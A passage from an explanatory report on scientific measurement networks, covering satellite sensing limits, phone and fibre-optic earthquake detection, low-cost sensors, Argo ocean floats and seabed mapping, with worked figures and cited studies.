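with pressures in hectopascals and temperature in kelvin. On a mild day at sea level, with P = 1,000, T = 288 and e = 10, the first term is about 269 and the second about 45. Above roughly ten kilometres the air is so dry that the second term hardly matters. N then gives the air's density, adding up the weight of the air above gives its pressure, and the two together give its temperature. Lower down, a single value of N cannot separate temperature from humidity, so analysts usually take an estimate of the temperature from a weather forecast and solve for the humidity.

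Spire, an American company, has dozens of small satellites that make these measurements. In an international trial called ROMEX, agencies and companies pooled the profiles they had collected between September and November 2022, about 35,000 a day. Spire supplied the most. But America's weather agency, NOAA, was buying only around 6,000 commercial profiles a day that year, mostly from Spire. In 2023 it agreed to buy up to about $60 million of such data over five years from Spire and a competitor, PlanetiQ. Capacity to make radio occultation measurements had grown faster than the budgets of the agencies that use them, leaving many profiles that forecasters did not routinely receive.

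### What more satellites cannot do

As with a telescope, the sharpness of a satellite's pictures depends on the width of its lens or mirror, known as its aperture. Light spreads out slightly after passing through any opening, and it spreads more when the opening is small. This is *diffraction*, and it blurs together points on the ground that are closer than

ground resolution = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude / aperture

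For green light at 550 nanometres, an altitude of 500 kilometres and a 10-centimetre lens, the diffraction limit on the ground is 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 500,000 / 0.1, or about 3.4 metres. A car would be little more than a dot. A thousand such satellites, each photographing a strip as wide as a Dove's, would photograph the car about eleven times a day, but no single picture would be sharper. Resolving 30 centimetres from the same height requires an aperture of about 1.1 metres, and so a much larger and more expensive satellite. Flying lower also improves resolution, but at 250 kilometres the thin air soon drags a satellite down unless it keeps firing its engine.

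Combining many pictures of the same place can reduce noise and recover detail lost between the camera's pixels, but it can't recover detail that the lens has blurred beyond this limit. A neural network trained on sharper pictures can add plausible detail, such as a windscreen on the car, but that detail comes from the pictures it was trained on.

Longer wavelengths need even larger instruments. In the infrared light used to measure ground temperature, the same 10-centimetre lens would resolve only about 60 metres. NASA's SMAP satellite measures soil moisture from natural radio waves about 21 centimetres long, and even with a six-metre antenna it can't distinguish areas less than about 40 kilometres apart. Radar is an exception because a radar satellite can combine echoes collected along its path as if they came from one very long antenna. The Finnish company ICEYE uses this method to get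 detail finer than a metre from satellites of around 100 kilograms. The method works because the satellite sends out its own signal and precisely records the timing of the echoes, and an ordinary camera can't do the same with sunlight.

Calibration is another difficulty for large fleets. To tell whether a forest is getting browner, researchers need to know that the camera has not changed. Landsat satellites carry lamps and panels of known brightness to check their instruments. Doves have no room for these, so Planet compares their pictures with those from Landsat and Europe's Sentinel-2, and also photographs the Moon. If Landsat reads 2% too bright, every Dove calibrated against it will also read about 2% too bright, and averaging over the fleet will not remove the error. Planet's fleet therefore depends partly on these large government satellites.

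Radio occultation is much easier to calibrate because the measurement is based on time, which atomic clocks keep extremely well. Weather centres can therefore compare profiles from different companies' satellites with little adjustment, which is a large part of the profiles' value to them.

Errors can also enter a long record when one satellite replaces another. Satellites have measured sea level by radar since 1992, and it has risen by a little over three millimetres a year on average. If a new satellite read ten millimetres too high and nobody noticed, the record would show a false jump equal to about three years of rise. NASA and its partners therefore fly each new satellite close behind the old one for several months, so that both measure the same water at almost the same time. A company that replaces its cameras every few years would have to repeat this comparison each time, and it has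 little commercial reason to keep an old design flying for a climate record.

### Cheap launch and space telescopes

Cheaper rockets have helped Earth observation, but their direct savings for space telescopes would be small because launch is a small part of a telescope's cost. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) gives an example in which launch makes up a fifth of a project's total cost, so making launch ten times cheaper saves 18% of the total. NASA agreed to pay about $255 million to launch the Roman telescope, or 6% of its $4.3 billion budget, so a tenfold cut would have saved a little over 5%.

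NASA also pays far more per kilogram than the market average. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes Moon Kim's analysis of 88 uncrewed missions launched between 1996 and 2024, which cost an average of $152,000 per kilogram to launch in 2023 dollars. After adjusting for differences between missions, Kim found that costs rose by 2.82% a year. Scientific spacecraft often need a rocket to themselves, even when they are light, and many travel well beyond low orbit, so a low price per kilogram on a full rocket is a poor guide to the cost of launching a telescope.

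A better argument for heavy rockets is that they would make telescopes easier to design. The astronomers Martin Elvis, Charles Lawrence and Sara Seager made this case in *Physics Today* in 2023. Engineers spend a lot of time and money making spacecraft light. If a spacecraft could weigh 100 tonnes, they could use thicker structures, heavier mirrors and ordinary components, and leave larger safety margins. Starship is also nine metres wide, so a mirror as wide as Webb's might fit inside without folding. That would remove many of the hinges, motors and latches that made Webb difficult to test.

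Other costs would stay much the same, because infrared detectors would be as hard to make and mirrors as slow to polish. The observatory would still need cold tests, and a heavier one would take longer to cool. The saving is hard to estimate from earlier missions. *Scenarios of future annual carbon footprints of astronomical research infrastructures* (2024) finds that cost generally rises with launch mass, but individual missions differ from the trend by 84% on average. Heavy missions also tend to carry more instruments, so the trend doesn't show how cost would change if engineers built the same telescope from heavier parts. Lazuli's team gave up a 6.5-metre mirror because of time and risk as well as money, and a cheaper rocket would have eased only some of those concerns.

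Cheap launch might help more if it led agencies to build several copies of a telescope. *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022) compares one-off projects with repeatable designs and finds that nine in ten of 118 NASA missions went over budget. Much of the cost of a one-off telescope comes from making sure it cannot fail, which would matter less if there were a second copy on the ground. But the agency would still have to pay for the second copy, and most of its cost would be the telescope rather than the rocket.

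Starship is not ready for this work either. So far it has carried only flat Starlink satellites, which leave through a narrow slot. A telescope would need a much larger door, and reaching Webb's distant orbit would also require refuelling in space or an extra rocket stage. If Rao is right about Falcon 9, SpaceX may keep much of the money Starship saves rather than pass it on to customers.

### Trails and radio noise

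Cheap launches have also made astronomy harder. Satellites reflect sunlight, especially in the hours after sunset and before dawn, and one that crosses a telescope's view during an exposure leaves a bright trail. Planet's 200 or so satellites add very little to the problem compared with SpaceX's Starlink, which had about 9,600 in orbit at the end of March 2026, roughly three-quarters of all active satellites that can manoeuvre.

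Satellites leave trails even in Hubble's pictures, because many orbit above it. Sandor Kruk and colleagues examined Hubble pictures from 2002 to 2021 and found trails in 2.7% of individual exposures overall and about 6% of those from 2021. Przemek Mróz and colleagues studied a wide-field survey in California and found that the share of its twilight pictures with Starlink trails rose from less than 0.5% in late 2019 to 18% in August 2021. Twilight pictures matter because astronomers use them to look for asteroids close to the Sun. However, the trails are thin, and the survey lost less than 0.1% of the pixels in an affected picture.

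In 2025, Alejandro Borlaff and colleagues modelled a sky with the 560,000 satellites that companies and governments had proposed by then. About a third of Hubble's exposures would contain a satellite trail, as would more than 96% of those from three space telescopes with wider views. Companies may never launch most of those satellites, but SpaceX's prospectus describes orbital data centres with potentially millions of satellites, starting as early as 2028.

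SpaceX fitted some of its satellites with visors to make them dimmer. Anthony Mallama found that the satellites with visors were about 70% dimmer than the original design, but at magnitude 5.9 they were still nearly three times as bright as the magnitude 7 limit astronomers had asked for. SpaceX later dropped the visors, partly because they blocked the lasers that link the satellites, and turned to coatings that reflect sunlight away from the Earth.

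Telescopes can also avoid some satellites if operators publish accurate orbits. Jinghan Alina Hu and colleagues simulated this for Rubin in 2022, using about 40,000 satellites. Halving the share of images with trails took up 10% of the observing time, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the trails cause. Software can find and mask a trail, and taking several exposures usually fills in the missing strip, but a brief flash hidden behind the trail is lost.

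Radio telescopes have a separate problem, because satellites' electronics leak unintended radio waves. Dylan Grigg and colleagues searched 76 million images from a prototype station in Australia for the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope now being built. In 2025 they reported more than 112,000 detections from 1,806 Starlink satellites, which appeared in up to 30% of the images in some datasets. Some of the signals were at frequencies reserved for astronomy. America's National Radio Astronomy Observatory has worked with SpaceX on a system that redirects or switches off a satellite's internet beams when it passes close to where a telescope is pointing. This reduces interference from the beams but not from the electronics, which would need better shielding before launch to stop the leaks.

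## Phones, cheap sensors and fibre-optic cables as measuring networks

Researchers can also collect measurements with devices that other people have already bought or installed, so the lead time can be short. Seismologists have taken this furthest, because the motion sensors in phones and the glass fibres in internet cables both respond when the ground shakes. But phone makers and cable companies did not design this hardware for seismology, and much of the work is separating earthquakes from everything else it records.

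### How phones detect an earthquake

Phones contain an accelerometer, a motion sensor that lets the screen turn when the phone tilts. When an Android phone is charging and lying still, Google's software checks the sensor for sudden jumps. A jump might come from an earthquake's P wave, which arrives first and does little damage, or from somebody bumping the table. Either way, the phone sends the reading and its approximate location to Google's servers. The servers then search for an earthquake whose time and place would explain the jumps that many phones reported.

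A trigger from one phone is weak evidence of an earthquake, but many phones rarely trigger together by chance. If each of 1,000 phones in a town triggered falsely once an hour, there would be about 0.3 false triggers in an average second, and twenty in the same second would practically never happen. P waves travel at roughly six kilometres a second, so phones 30 kilometres further from the source should trigger about five seconds later. This delay helps distinguish earthquakes from thunder, which spreads much more slowly, and from mass notifications, which make phones vibrate almost simultaneously.

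*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen, 2025) describes the first three years of this system, Android Earthquake Alerts. Between April 2021 and March 2024 it detected 11,231 earthquakes, about 312 a month. Of these, 85% matched an entry in a conventional earthquake catalogue, and the team reviewed the others separately. The system sent alerts in 98 countries for earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that about 250 million people had access to earthquake warnings in 2019 and 2.5 billion do now, largely because of the phones.

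Live Science's *Google has turned 2 billion smartphones into a global earthquake warning system* reports that only three of the system's first 1,279 alerts were false, two caused by thunderstorms and one by a mass notification. That count excludes alerts for real earthquakes that went to the wrong area. The alert area depends on the estimated magnitude, and Stogaitis reports that the median error of the first estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 magnitude units over three years. An error of 0.25 means misjudging the size of the ground motion by a factor of about 1.8.

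### Warnings for large earthquakes

Google sends two main kinds of earthquake alert. "Take Action", for moderate or stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. "Be Aware", for weak shaking, is an ordinary notification.

On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey at 4.17 am. Google's phone-based alert system detected it about seven seconds after it began but first estimated its magnitude at 4.5, and the estimate never rose above 4.9. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 22,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. The BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reports that the system sent only 469 Take Action alerts and half a million quieter alerts, which would not have woken people whose phones were on Do Not Disturb. More than 55,000 people died in this earthquake and another that day.

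Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* attributes the failure partly to software that used only ten seconds of data, although the fault took more than a minute to finish breaking. Some phones were also noisy and triggered late, and the Be Aware alerts made phones vibrate, which disturbed the accelerometers recording the earthquake. Google extended the window to thirty seconds, excluded noisier phones and stopped the vibration. When its engineers ran the earthquake through the new software, the magnitude estimate reached 7.4 after 24 seconds, and ten million phones would have received Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds' warning.

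The engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this earthquake, so the rerun is a weak test of how the system would handle a different one. But it suggests that the failure was largely analysis-limited, since better software got a much better answer from the phones already there. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* supports this with evidence from a separate phone app, Earthquake Network, which issued warnings up to 58 seconds before strong shaking in the same earthquake.

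Some of the difficulty is physical, because a large earthquake begins at one point on a fault and spreads, and nobody can measure its final size while it is still growing. Waiting improves the estimate but leaves less time for a warning.

Small errors in estimated magnitude can also greatly reduce how many people are alerted. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes a magnitude 6.2 earthquake under the Sea of Marmara in April 2025. The system detected it in 5.31 seconds, sooner than the conventional stations could, because 560 phones triggered within 30 kilometres of the epicentre, an area with only two stations. About 90% of the people in the area of weak or stronger shaking were in places that received a timely Be Aware alert. But the magnitude estimate peaked at 6.04, and although this error of 0.16 was smaller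 than the system's median error, it made the Take Action area too small. Of about eight million people exposed to moderate or stronger shaking, only 1% were in places that received that alert, and it came after the shaking.

In June 2026, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela and killed more than 2,000 people. *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026) reports that the system sent 11.4 million alerts. Of these, 1.4 million were Take Action alerts, far more than the 469 sent for the first of the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. We can't tell from the total how many people received an alert before strong shaking reached them.

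### Measuring strain with light

*Distributed acoustic sensing* turns an optical fibre into a long row of strain sensors. Researchers connect one end to an interrogator, a box containing a laser and a computer, which sends short pulses of light down the fibre. Microscopic flaws in the glass scatter a little of this light back. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so light that returns after 100 microseconds has travelled 10 kilometres out and 10 kilometres back. By timing the returning light, one interrogator can distinguish thousands of points along the fibre.

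If the ground stretches a section of the fibre, light from the far end of that section has slightly further to travel than before. It therefore returns at a different point in its wave cycle, or *phase*. The change in phase is

Δφ = 4π n ξ L ε / λ

Here L is the length of the section, ε is the fraction by which it stretches and λ is the wavelength of the light. The refractive index of the glass, n, is about 1.47, and ξ, about 0.78, corrects for how stretching changes that index. If a ten-metre section stretches by ten nanometres, the phase of 1,550-nanometre light shifts by about five degrees, which an interrogator can measure.

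In May 2022 James Atterholt of the US Geological Survey and his team attached an interrogator to an unused telephone-company fibre near Mendocino, California. Scientific American's *Telecom Cables Measured an Earthquake in Incredible Detail* reports that 15 kilometres of it provided 2,800 sensing points, or about one every five metres. On 5 December 2024 a magnitude 7 earthquake struck nearby. The fibre recorded the rupture moving east, slowing near the junction of three tectonic plates and then accelerating until it outran its own shear waves. The existing seismometers would have provided comparable data only if an even larger earthquake had struck almost directly beneath them. The fibre did not shorten the wait for such an event, and the team had been recording for two and a half years when this earthquake came.

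### Listening on the seabed

Fibres are especially useful under the sea, where seismometers are scarce and expensive to install. In a four-day test, researchers used 20 kilometres of a research cable in Monterey Bay, California, as the equivalent of 10,000 seismic stations. They recorded a magnitude 3.5 earthquake 45 kilometres away and found previously unknown faults, as MIT Technology Review's *Underwater fiber-optic cables have spotted unknown faults in the ocean floor* (2019) reports.

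A much longer experiment in the same bay produced more data than people could search by hand. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term marine acoustic and seismic monitoring using distributed acoustic sensing*, trained a neural network to find and classify signals in nearly four years of recordings. It identified more than 620,000 events, of which over 510,000 were the calls of blue and fin whales. The others included local earthquakes, ships and sound waves from distant earthquakes and volcanoes in the Pacific. The whale calls followed the same seasonal pattern as those recorded by underwater microphones, which is good evidence that most of the classifications were right.

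Until recently this method worked only within about 100 kilometres of shore (Marra, 2022). The returning light grows fainter with distance, and the amplifiers in long cables normally block light travelling backwards. Some researchers get further by taking one measurement for each span between amplifiers, but this loses much of the fine detail. *Per-Span Microwave Frequency Fiber Interferometry in Subsea Cables* (2026) used such a method to record tides, storms and distant earthquakes, including one of magnitude 7.6 off Japan.

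According to heise online's *4400 km long*, another team has now used distributed acoustic sensing on a working cable between California and Hawaii without interrupting internet traffic. The cable provided the equivalent of more than 44,000 stations 100 metres apart, and recorded a very large earthquake in Kamchatka and faint traces of its tsunami.

The comparison with 44,000 stations overstates how much information the fibre provides. A long wave from a distant earthquake stretches hundreds of neighbouring points at almost the same time, so they provide much less independent information than the same number of stations spread across the Pacific. A fibre also measures stretching only along its own length, whereas a good seismometer records motion in three directions. If a P wave travels at an angle θ to the fibre, the strain it produces along the fibre is proportional to cos²θ. At 60 degrees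 that is a quarter of the full strain, and at 90 degrees it is zero. Every point on a straight section misses P waves travelling at right angles to it, so adding more points there doesn't help detect them. Smith, Belal and colleagues examined this directional effect on a 30-kilometre seabed cable in *Azimuthal sensitivity and spatio-temporal decimation of data from distributed acoustic sensing*, because it affects how reliably such a cable could give early warning.

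Permission to use fibre-optic cables may be harder to get than the data. The seismologist Andreas Fichtner told *Science* that armed forces might object because the cables could track submarines, and that cable companies might not want to reveal exact routes. If scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements, others would struggle to reproduce their results.

### Seismometers for a few hundred dollars

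A Raspberry Shake is a small seismometer built around a hobbyist computer. Owners usually leave it on a solid floor, so it can detect much weaker motion than a phone on a bedside table. One model, with a geophone for vertical motion and three accelerometers, costs a few hundred dollars, while research seismometers generally cost thousands.

In laboratory tests of three of these instruments, the geophones' sensitivity was within 4% of the stated value. The instruments' main weakness is *self-noise*, the signal they produce even when the ground is still. A comparison in Oklahoma tested 23 privately owned Shakes against research-grade instruments. At the same distance, the Shakes needed an earthquake about 0.3 magnitude units larger to give a reliable magnitude, which means ground motion about twice as strong. Since earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude,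 a Shake can measure about half as many as a research station in the same place. Seismologists can compensate by placing Shakes closer together, so that some are nearer to each earthquake.

Distant earthquakes are harder to record with cheap sensors. A geophone contains a weight on a spring, and below the spring's natural frequency its output falls with the square of the frequency. Many cheap geophones have a natural frequency of 4.5 hertz. Arosio (2023), in *Lab and Field Tests of a Low‐Cost 3‐Component Seismometer*, tested an instrument that uses heavy damping to extend this range down to 0.5 hertz. But large, distant earthquakes send out surface waves at around 0.05 hertz. At that frequency, a sensor whose response starts to fall at 0.5 hertz would produce only a hundredth of its normal output. Amplifying the output would also amplify the electronic noise. By the square-root rule, it would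 take 10,000 instruments to recover that factor of a hundred by averaging, and they would cost much more than one research seismometer.

Choosing a better cheap sensor can also improve recordings. *Performance Evaluation and Field Validation of Next-Generation QMEMS Accelerometers* (2026) found that, in a 22-station network in Catania, Sicily, a low-cost accelerometer with less self-noise consistently made better recordings than a popular competing model.

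### Errors that every sensor shares

If n sensors each have random, independent noise of typical size σ, and all of them also read too high by the same amount b, the typical error of their average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

Adding sensors reduces only the second term. If b is 3.6 and σ is 5, the typical error is 6.2 with one sensor, 3.63 with a hundred and 3.60 with ten thousand.

Low-cost air-quality monitors have this problem. Thousands of households have put up PurpleAir monitors, which use a laser to estimate the concentration of fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5. In humid air the particles absorb water and swell, so they scatter more light and the reading rises. When researchers compared these monitors with official ones in 16 American states, the raw readings were about 40% too high in most parts of the country. They fitted a correction that the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted:

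corrected PM2.5 = 0.524 × raw reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

The correction lowers a raw reading of 20 micrograms per cubic metre to 13.6 at 30% humidity and to 10.2 at 70%. It cut the typical error from 8 micrograms per cubic metre to 3, where the average concentration was 9. More complicated formulas did little better on separate data.

The correction depends on where the official monitors were. In *Calibration of PurpleAir low-cost particulate matter sensors* (2024), Mathieu-Campbell, Guo and colleagues point out that few of the sites were in the south-eastern United States, the most humid part of the country, and develop a separate model for humid conditions. A cheap network can fill the gaps between expensive monitors, but it still needs some of those monitors in each kind of climate.

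Phones are much harder to calibrate in this way because nobody knows which floor a phone is on or what it is resting on. Finazzi, Cotton and Bossu, in *Citizens’ smartphones unravel earthquake shaking in urban areas*, studied this at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area near Naples with 29 seismic stations and 8,151 phones running the Earthquake Network app. Only charging phones could take part, so between 56 and 441 recorded each of the four earthquakes used. On average the phones read about 1.67 times too high in strong shaking and three times too high in weak shaking.

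The team worked around this bias by comparing phones with other phones. For each earthquake, they calculated separately for phones and stations how shaking faded with distance, and mapped where each kind of device recorded more or less shaking than expected at that distance. If all the phones read too high by about the same factor, a neighbourhood that shakes unusually hard still stands out. The phone map and the station map agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84. With the stations alone, the team could identify unusually strong or weak shaking over 30% of the area, and adding the phones raised this to 61%.

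### Where there are no phones or cables

Allen reports that phones can detect some earthquakes hundreds of kilometres offshore but miss those on most mid-ocean ridges. On land, Mousavi and colleagues expect phones to be slower than a well-spaced seismic network wherever few people live. Cables could fill some of the gaps at sea. *Monitoring of Tele-seismic Events Using Multiple Trans-oceanic Telecom Cables* (Mazur, 2025) describes distant earthquakes recorded on three cables at once. Those three are less than 1% of the world's total, and Mazur estimates that hundreds of cables could provide several thousand stations on the ocean floor. But companies lay cables where they expect internet traffic, so large areas would still have none. Even a complete network would sit on the seabed, so oceanographers would still need instruments that move up and down through the water to measure its temperature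 and saltiness.

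## Robotic floats and the unmeasured deep ocean

Seawater blocks most of the signals that satellites rely on. The microwaves that satellites use to measure sea temperature come from the top few millimetres of water, and very little sunlight gets below 200 metres. The ocean averages about 3,700 metres deep. Dove, Forget and colleagues write in *Argo at a Crossroads* that satellite coverage is largely restricted to the surface and the upper tens of metres. Until about 2000, most measurements of deeper water came from research ships, which had to stop and lower instruments on a cable.

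### How an Argo float works

Argo is an international fleet of about 4,000 drifting floats. Each float is a cylinder about as tall as a person, with no propeller. To rise, it pumps oil from inside its hull into a bladder on the outside. This increases the float's volume but not its mass, so it becomes less dense than the water around it. It sinks when it lets the oil back in.

A float sinks to 1,000 metres and drifts there with the current for about nine days. It then dives to 2,000 metres and rises to the surface, measuring temperature, salinity and pressure on the way up. At a typical speed of ten centimetres a second, the climb takes five to six hours. At the surface the float finds its position by GPS, transmits its readings by satellite and sinks again. The cycle takes ten days. The distance between one surfacing and the next shows how fast the deep current is moving.

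A float lasts about five years before its battery runs out, and crews rarely retrieve it. At one profile every ten days, 4,000 floats produce about 146,000 profiles a year. Dove and colleagues estimate that a standard Argo profile costs less than $250, compared with more than $10,000 for one from a ship. If every float were the standard kind, the array would cost less than $37 million a year.

Oceanographers proposed Argo in 1998 and launched the first floats the following year, a far shorter lead time than any large telescope's. They could use the data long before the array was complete. The fleet reached 3,000 floats in 2007 and has now collected more than three million profiles. About 30 countries operate floats, according to Wijffels and King's *Status of Argo and OneArgo*, but the United States contributes far more than any other. NOAA's *AOML US Argo DAC Monthly Metrics* (2026) lists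 2,302 active American floats in June 2026.

### Three hundred kilometres between floats

The ocean covers 361 million square kilometres, so an array of 4,000 floats has one for about every 90,000 square kilometres. If they were evenly spaced, neighbouring floats would be about 300 kilometres apart. Much of the ocean's variation comes from eddies, swirling masses of warm or cold water typically 100 to 300 kilometres across. An eddy can therefore pass between floats undetected.

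Spacing floats 50 kilometres apart, so that even a small eddy would usually contain several, would take about 144,000 floats. At $250 a profile, each float costs about $9,000 a year, so the array would cost $1.3 billion a year. That is an enormous sum for oceanography, though eight years of it would cost about as much as NASA spent on the Webb telescope.

Argo's designers wanted to measure slow changes across whole oceans, so they could treat eddies as noise and average them out. Suppose eddies typically shift the average temperature of the water beneath a float by 0.5 °C. If these shifts are independent from float to float, averaging across 4,000 floats reduces the error to 0.5/√4,000, or about 0.008 °C.

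The warming signal is about the same size. *Ocean Heat Content Sets Another Record in 2025* (Pan, Cheng and Abraham, 2026) estimates that the top 2,000 metres of the ocean gained about 23 ± 8 zettajoules of heat between 2024 and 2025. That is nearly forty times the energy people use in a year, but spread evenly through that water, it would raise the temperature by only about 0.008 °C. Researchers can detect the warming because they average measurements from many ten-day cycles.

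In *Critical dependence of global ocean heat monitoring on the ocean observing system* (2026), Lijing Cheng and colleagues tested how much these estimates depend on the amount of data by randomly deleting observations from the global record, which includes data from ships and buoys as well as Argo. Eos' *Changes in Funding Could Tank Quality of Ocean Heat Content Data* reports that deleting 20% of the observations raised the error in the yearly heating rate by about 33%, and deleting 80% raised it by about 97%. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the warming could not be told apart from noise with 80% deleted.

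Deleting all the American data, a little over half the total, raised the error by 163%. This was a much larger increase than deleting 80% of the data at random caused, because the United States provides crucial coverage of the Arctic and the tropics. As a rough guide, the same increase would widen the uncertainty in the 2025 figure from 8 zettajoules to 21, almost as much as the heat gained.

### Deeper floats and chemical sensors

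About half the ocean's water lies below 2,000 metres, where standard floats do not go. Deep Argo floats can reach 6,000 metres, but they need stronger hulls and use more energy. Pushing a given volume of oil out of the hull takes three times as much work at 6,000 metres as at 2,000, because the pressure is three times as high.

Biogeochemical floats, known as BGC-Argo, carry sensors for oxygen, nitrate, acidity, chlorophyll, suspended particles and light. Oceanographers use them to study how the sea absorbs carbon dioxide and where it is losing oxygen. A BGC profile costs $800 to $900, according to Dove and colleagues.

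The planned array, called OneArgo, would have 2,500 standard floats, 1,000 BGC floats and 1,200 deep floats. Its supporters propose completing it by 2030. In the mid-2020s, several hundred BGC floats were working, but only about 200 deep floats were, a sixth of the target. The plan would change what the array measures far more than it would reduce the spacing between floats, which would still be about 280 kilometres.

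Deep floats would particularly improve estimates of how much heat the ocean absorbs. Researchers attribute roughly a tenth of recent ocean warming to water below 2,000 metres, but this figure comes mainly from measurements taken by ships that repeat the same routes about once a decade. A 2015 design study by Gregory Johnson and colleagues found that 1,200 deep floats would reduce uncertainty in the deep warming trend several-fold.

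### How much of the seabed anyone has seen

Ships map the seabed with sonar, sending out a fan of sound pulses and timing the echoes. In water 4,000 metres deep, one pass can cover a strip more than ten kilometres wide. In April, Seabed 2030 (2026), a project to map the entire ocean floor by the end of the decade, announced that 28.7% was complete. The figure a year earlier was 27.3%, according to GEBCO (2026), the international body that publishes the map. At that rate, mapping the rest would take about fifty years.

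Mapping has not sped up recently. The project added almost five million square kilometres in the latest year, compared with 5.4 million in the year to June 2023, according to Spatial Source's *Global seafloor success* (2023). Some of the new coverage came from previously unshared surveys. More sharing would improve the map without new voyages, but nobody knows how much unshared data remains.

Sonar maps show the shape of the seabed, but researchers need cameras to see what lives there. In *How little we've seen*, Bell, Johannes and colleagues (2025) collected records of 43,681 dives below 200 metres since 1958 and estimated in two ways how much seabed had been filmed or photographed. They first used the recorded tracks of several vehicles to find the average area seen per dive, assuming a view 10 to 20 metres wide. Multiplying this by the number of dives and removing overlaps gave at most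 2,130 square kilometres. For the second estimate, they calculated that a vehicle sees about 2.9 square kilometres a year and assumed that 20 vehicles had worked for 66 years, which gave 3,823 square kilometres.

These areas are 0.0006% and 0.001% of the deep seafloor. The records leave out many naval and commercial dives, but even if the true area were ten times larger, it would be about 0.01%. Seeing the whole deep seafloor once would take 1,000 vehicles, working at the present rate, more than 100,000 years.

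A well-chosen sample could show what typical seafloor is like without researchers having to see every square metre, but the existing sample is far from representative. About 65% of the observations come from within 200 nautical miles of the United States, Japan or New Zealand, and almost half of all dives in underwater canyons went to one canyon off California. Three-quarters of the ocean is between 2,000 and 6,000 metres deep, but only about a quarter of dives in the 2010s went below 2,000 metres.

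Even a perfectly random sample would probably miss rare things. In 1971 a standard reference book described deep-sea life as extremely sparse. Six years later, an expedition found hydrothermal vents, hot springs on the seabed where dense communities of animals depend on chemical energy instead of sunlight. Bell and colleagues cite an estimate that all such vents cover about 50 square kilometres. A random sample as large as the area of deep seabed seen so far would contain, on average, less than 600 square metres of vents. Explorers now find vents much more efficiently by using sonar and chemical sensors to decide where to dive, so better analysis can help choose where to look next.

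### Estimating deep water from the surface

Satellites provide some indirect information about deeper water. Water expands as it warms, so the sea surface stands slightly higher above a warm column than a cold one, and satellites can measure this height by radar. Warming a 500-metre layer by 1 °C raises the surface by about ten centimetres, but so does warming a 250-metre layer by 2 °C. Height alone therefore cannot show where in the column the heat is. Earlier temperature profiles from the same area can help, because they show which vertical distributions of heat are common there.

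In *TS-Cast*, Chae, Donohue and Park (2026) trained a neural network to do this in the north-western Pacific. The network starts with the usual temperature and salinity for each month at a given place, then adjusts them using 31 days of satellite measurements of sea-surface height, temperature and salinity. They trained it on about 155,000 profiles collected by Argo floats and ships between 1993 and 2020, and tested it on 23,631 profiles from the following three years.

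The network's typical temperature error was generally below 1 °C, much smaller than that of the monthly averages alone. The network was also about as accurate as GLORYS12, a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs the past ocean by combining observations with a computer model. GLORYS12 had an advantage in this comparison because it had already used the test profiles, while the network had not. A second test used seabed instruments that time sound pulses through the water. Neither the network nor GLORYS12 had used data from these instruments, and the network matched their measurements more closely.

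The network's error was largest between 40 and 45 degrees north, where warm and cold currents meet, reaching nearly 2 °C. The network also missed most changes that took less than about 20 days. Detecting a repeating change requires at least two measurements per cycle, and the satellites that measure sea height return to the same place about every ten days. Chae and colleagues conclude that the satellite data limit the network's accuracy, so a larger network would not solve this problem. The method also covers only the top 700 metres or so.

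A global test was less encouraging. Donike, Cartuyvels and colleagues (2026), in *OceanDepths*, matched 9.5 million profiles with satellite data on a grid of cells about 11 kilometres wide. In a given week, the profiles fill about 0.01% of the cells at each depth. The team withheld a fifth of the profiles from one week in 2018 and used several simple neural networks to predict them from the remaining profiles and the satellite surface data. The best network had a typical temperature error of 1.09 °C, compared with 0.97 °C when the long-term average for each place was used as the prediction. For salinity, the best network's error was about 5% lower than that of the long-term average.

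These were baseline models, meant for other researchers to improve on. They also lacked the sea-height measurements that *TS-Cast* used, which may explain much of the difference. A harder problem is that Argo has few profiles near coasts, under ice and below 2,000 metres. Reconstructions would be most useful in those places, but researchers have little data there to train the models or check the results.

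Reconstructions like these can help map eddies between floats, but they are a poor substitute for floats in measuring long-term warming. An error of 1 °C in one profile is more than a hundred times the ocean's average warming in a year. Averaging many estimates would reduce random errors but not a bias they all shared. Such a bias could appear if climate change altered the relationship between the surface and the deep water, and researchers would need new profiles from below the surface to detect it.

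Existing float data can still yield new measurements. GO-BGC, an American programme that deploys BGC floats, reports that researchers used a statistical method to recover chemical measurements from data the global array had already recorded. These measurements help track nitrogen in waters with very little oxygen.

### What limits the array

Floats are quick to deploy, but operators may have to wait for a ship that is going to the right place. In September 2025, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts listed 119 floats in stock and planned to send some out on research cruises, an Argentine navy icebreaker and a cargo ship bound for Jamaica (WHOI, 2025). Remote areas of the Southern Ocean are especially hard to supply because few ships go there.

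Surfacing every five days would drain a float's batteries about twice as fast, so each float would collect roughly the same number of profiles over its life. But operators can change a float's schedule by satellite, and Dove and colleagues suggest that AI could help adapt sampling to changing conditions, for example by scheduling more profiles where a forecast is uncertain.

The array also depends on very few sensor makers. Argo Canada deployed 12 standard floats in 2025, all with sensors from the American company Sea-Bird, although its competitor RBR is Canadian (Argo Canada, 2026). Many Sea-Bird sensors made in the late 2010s gradually began to read too salty. Analysts had to compare the floats with accurate ship measurements to correct this shared error.

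The need for permission also constrains floats, because coastal countries control marine research within 200 nautical miles of their shores. This area covers about 42% of the ocean, and floats cannot steer around it. International rules let standard Argo floats drift through these waters if operators notify the countries that ask. According to slides presented at the National Academies, BGC floats can also make sustained observations there as part of OneArgo, provided operators are transparent about what the floats are doing.

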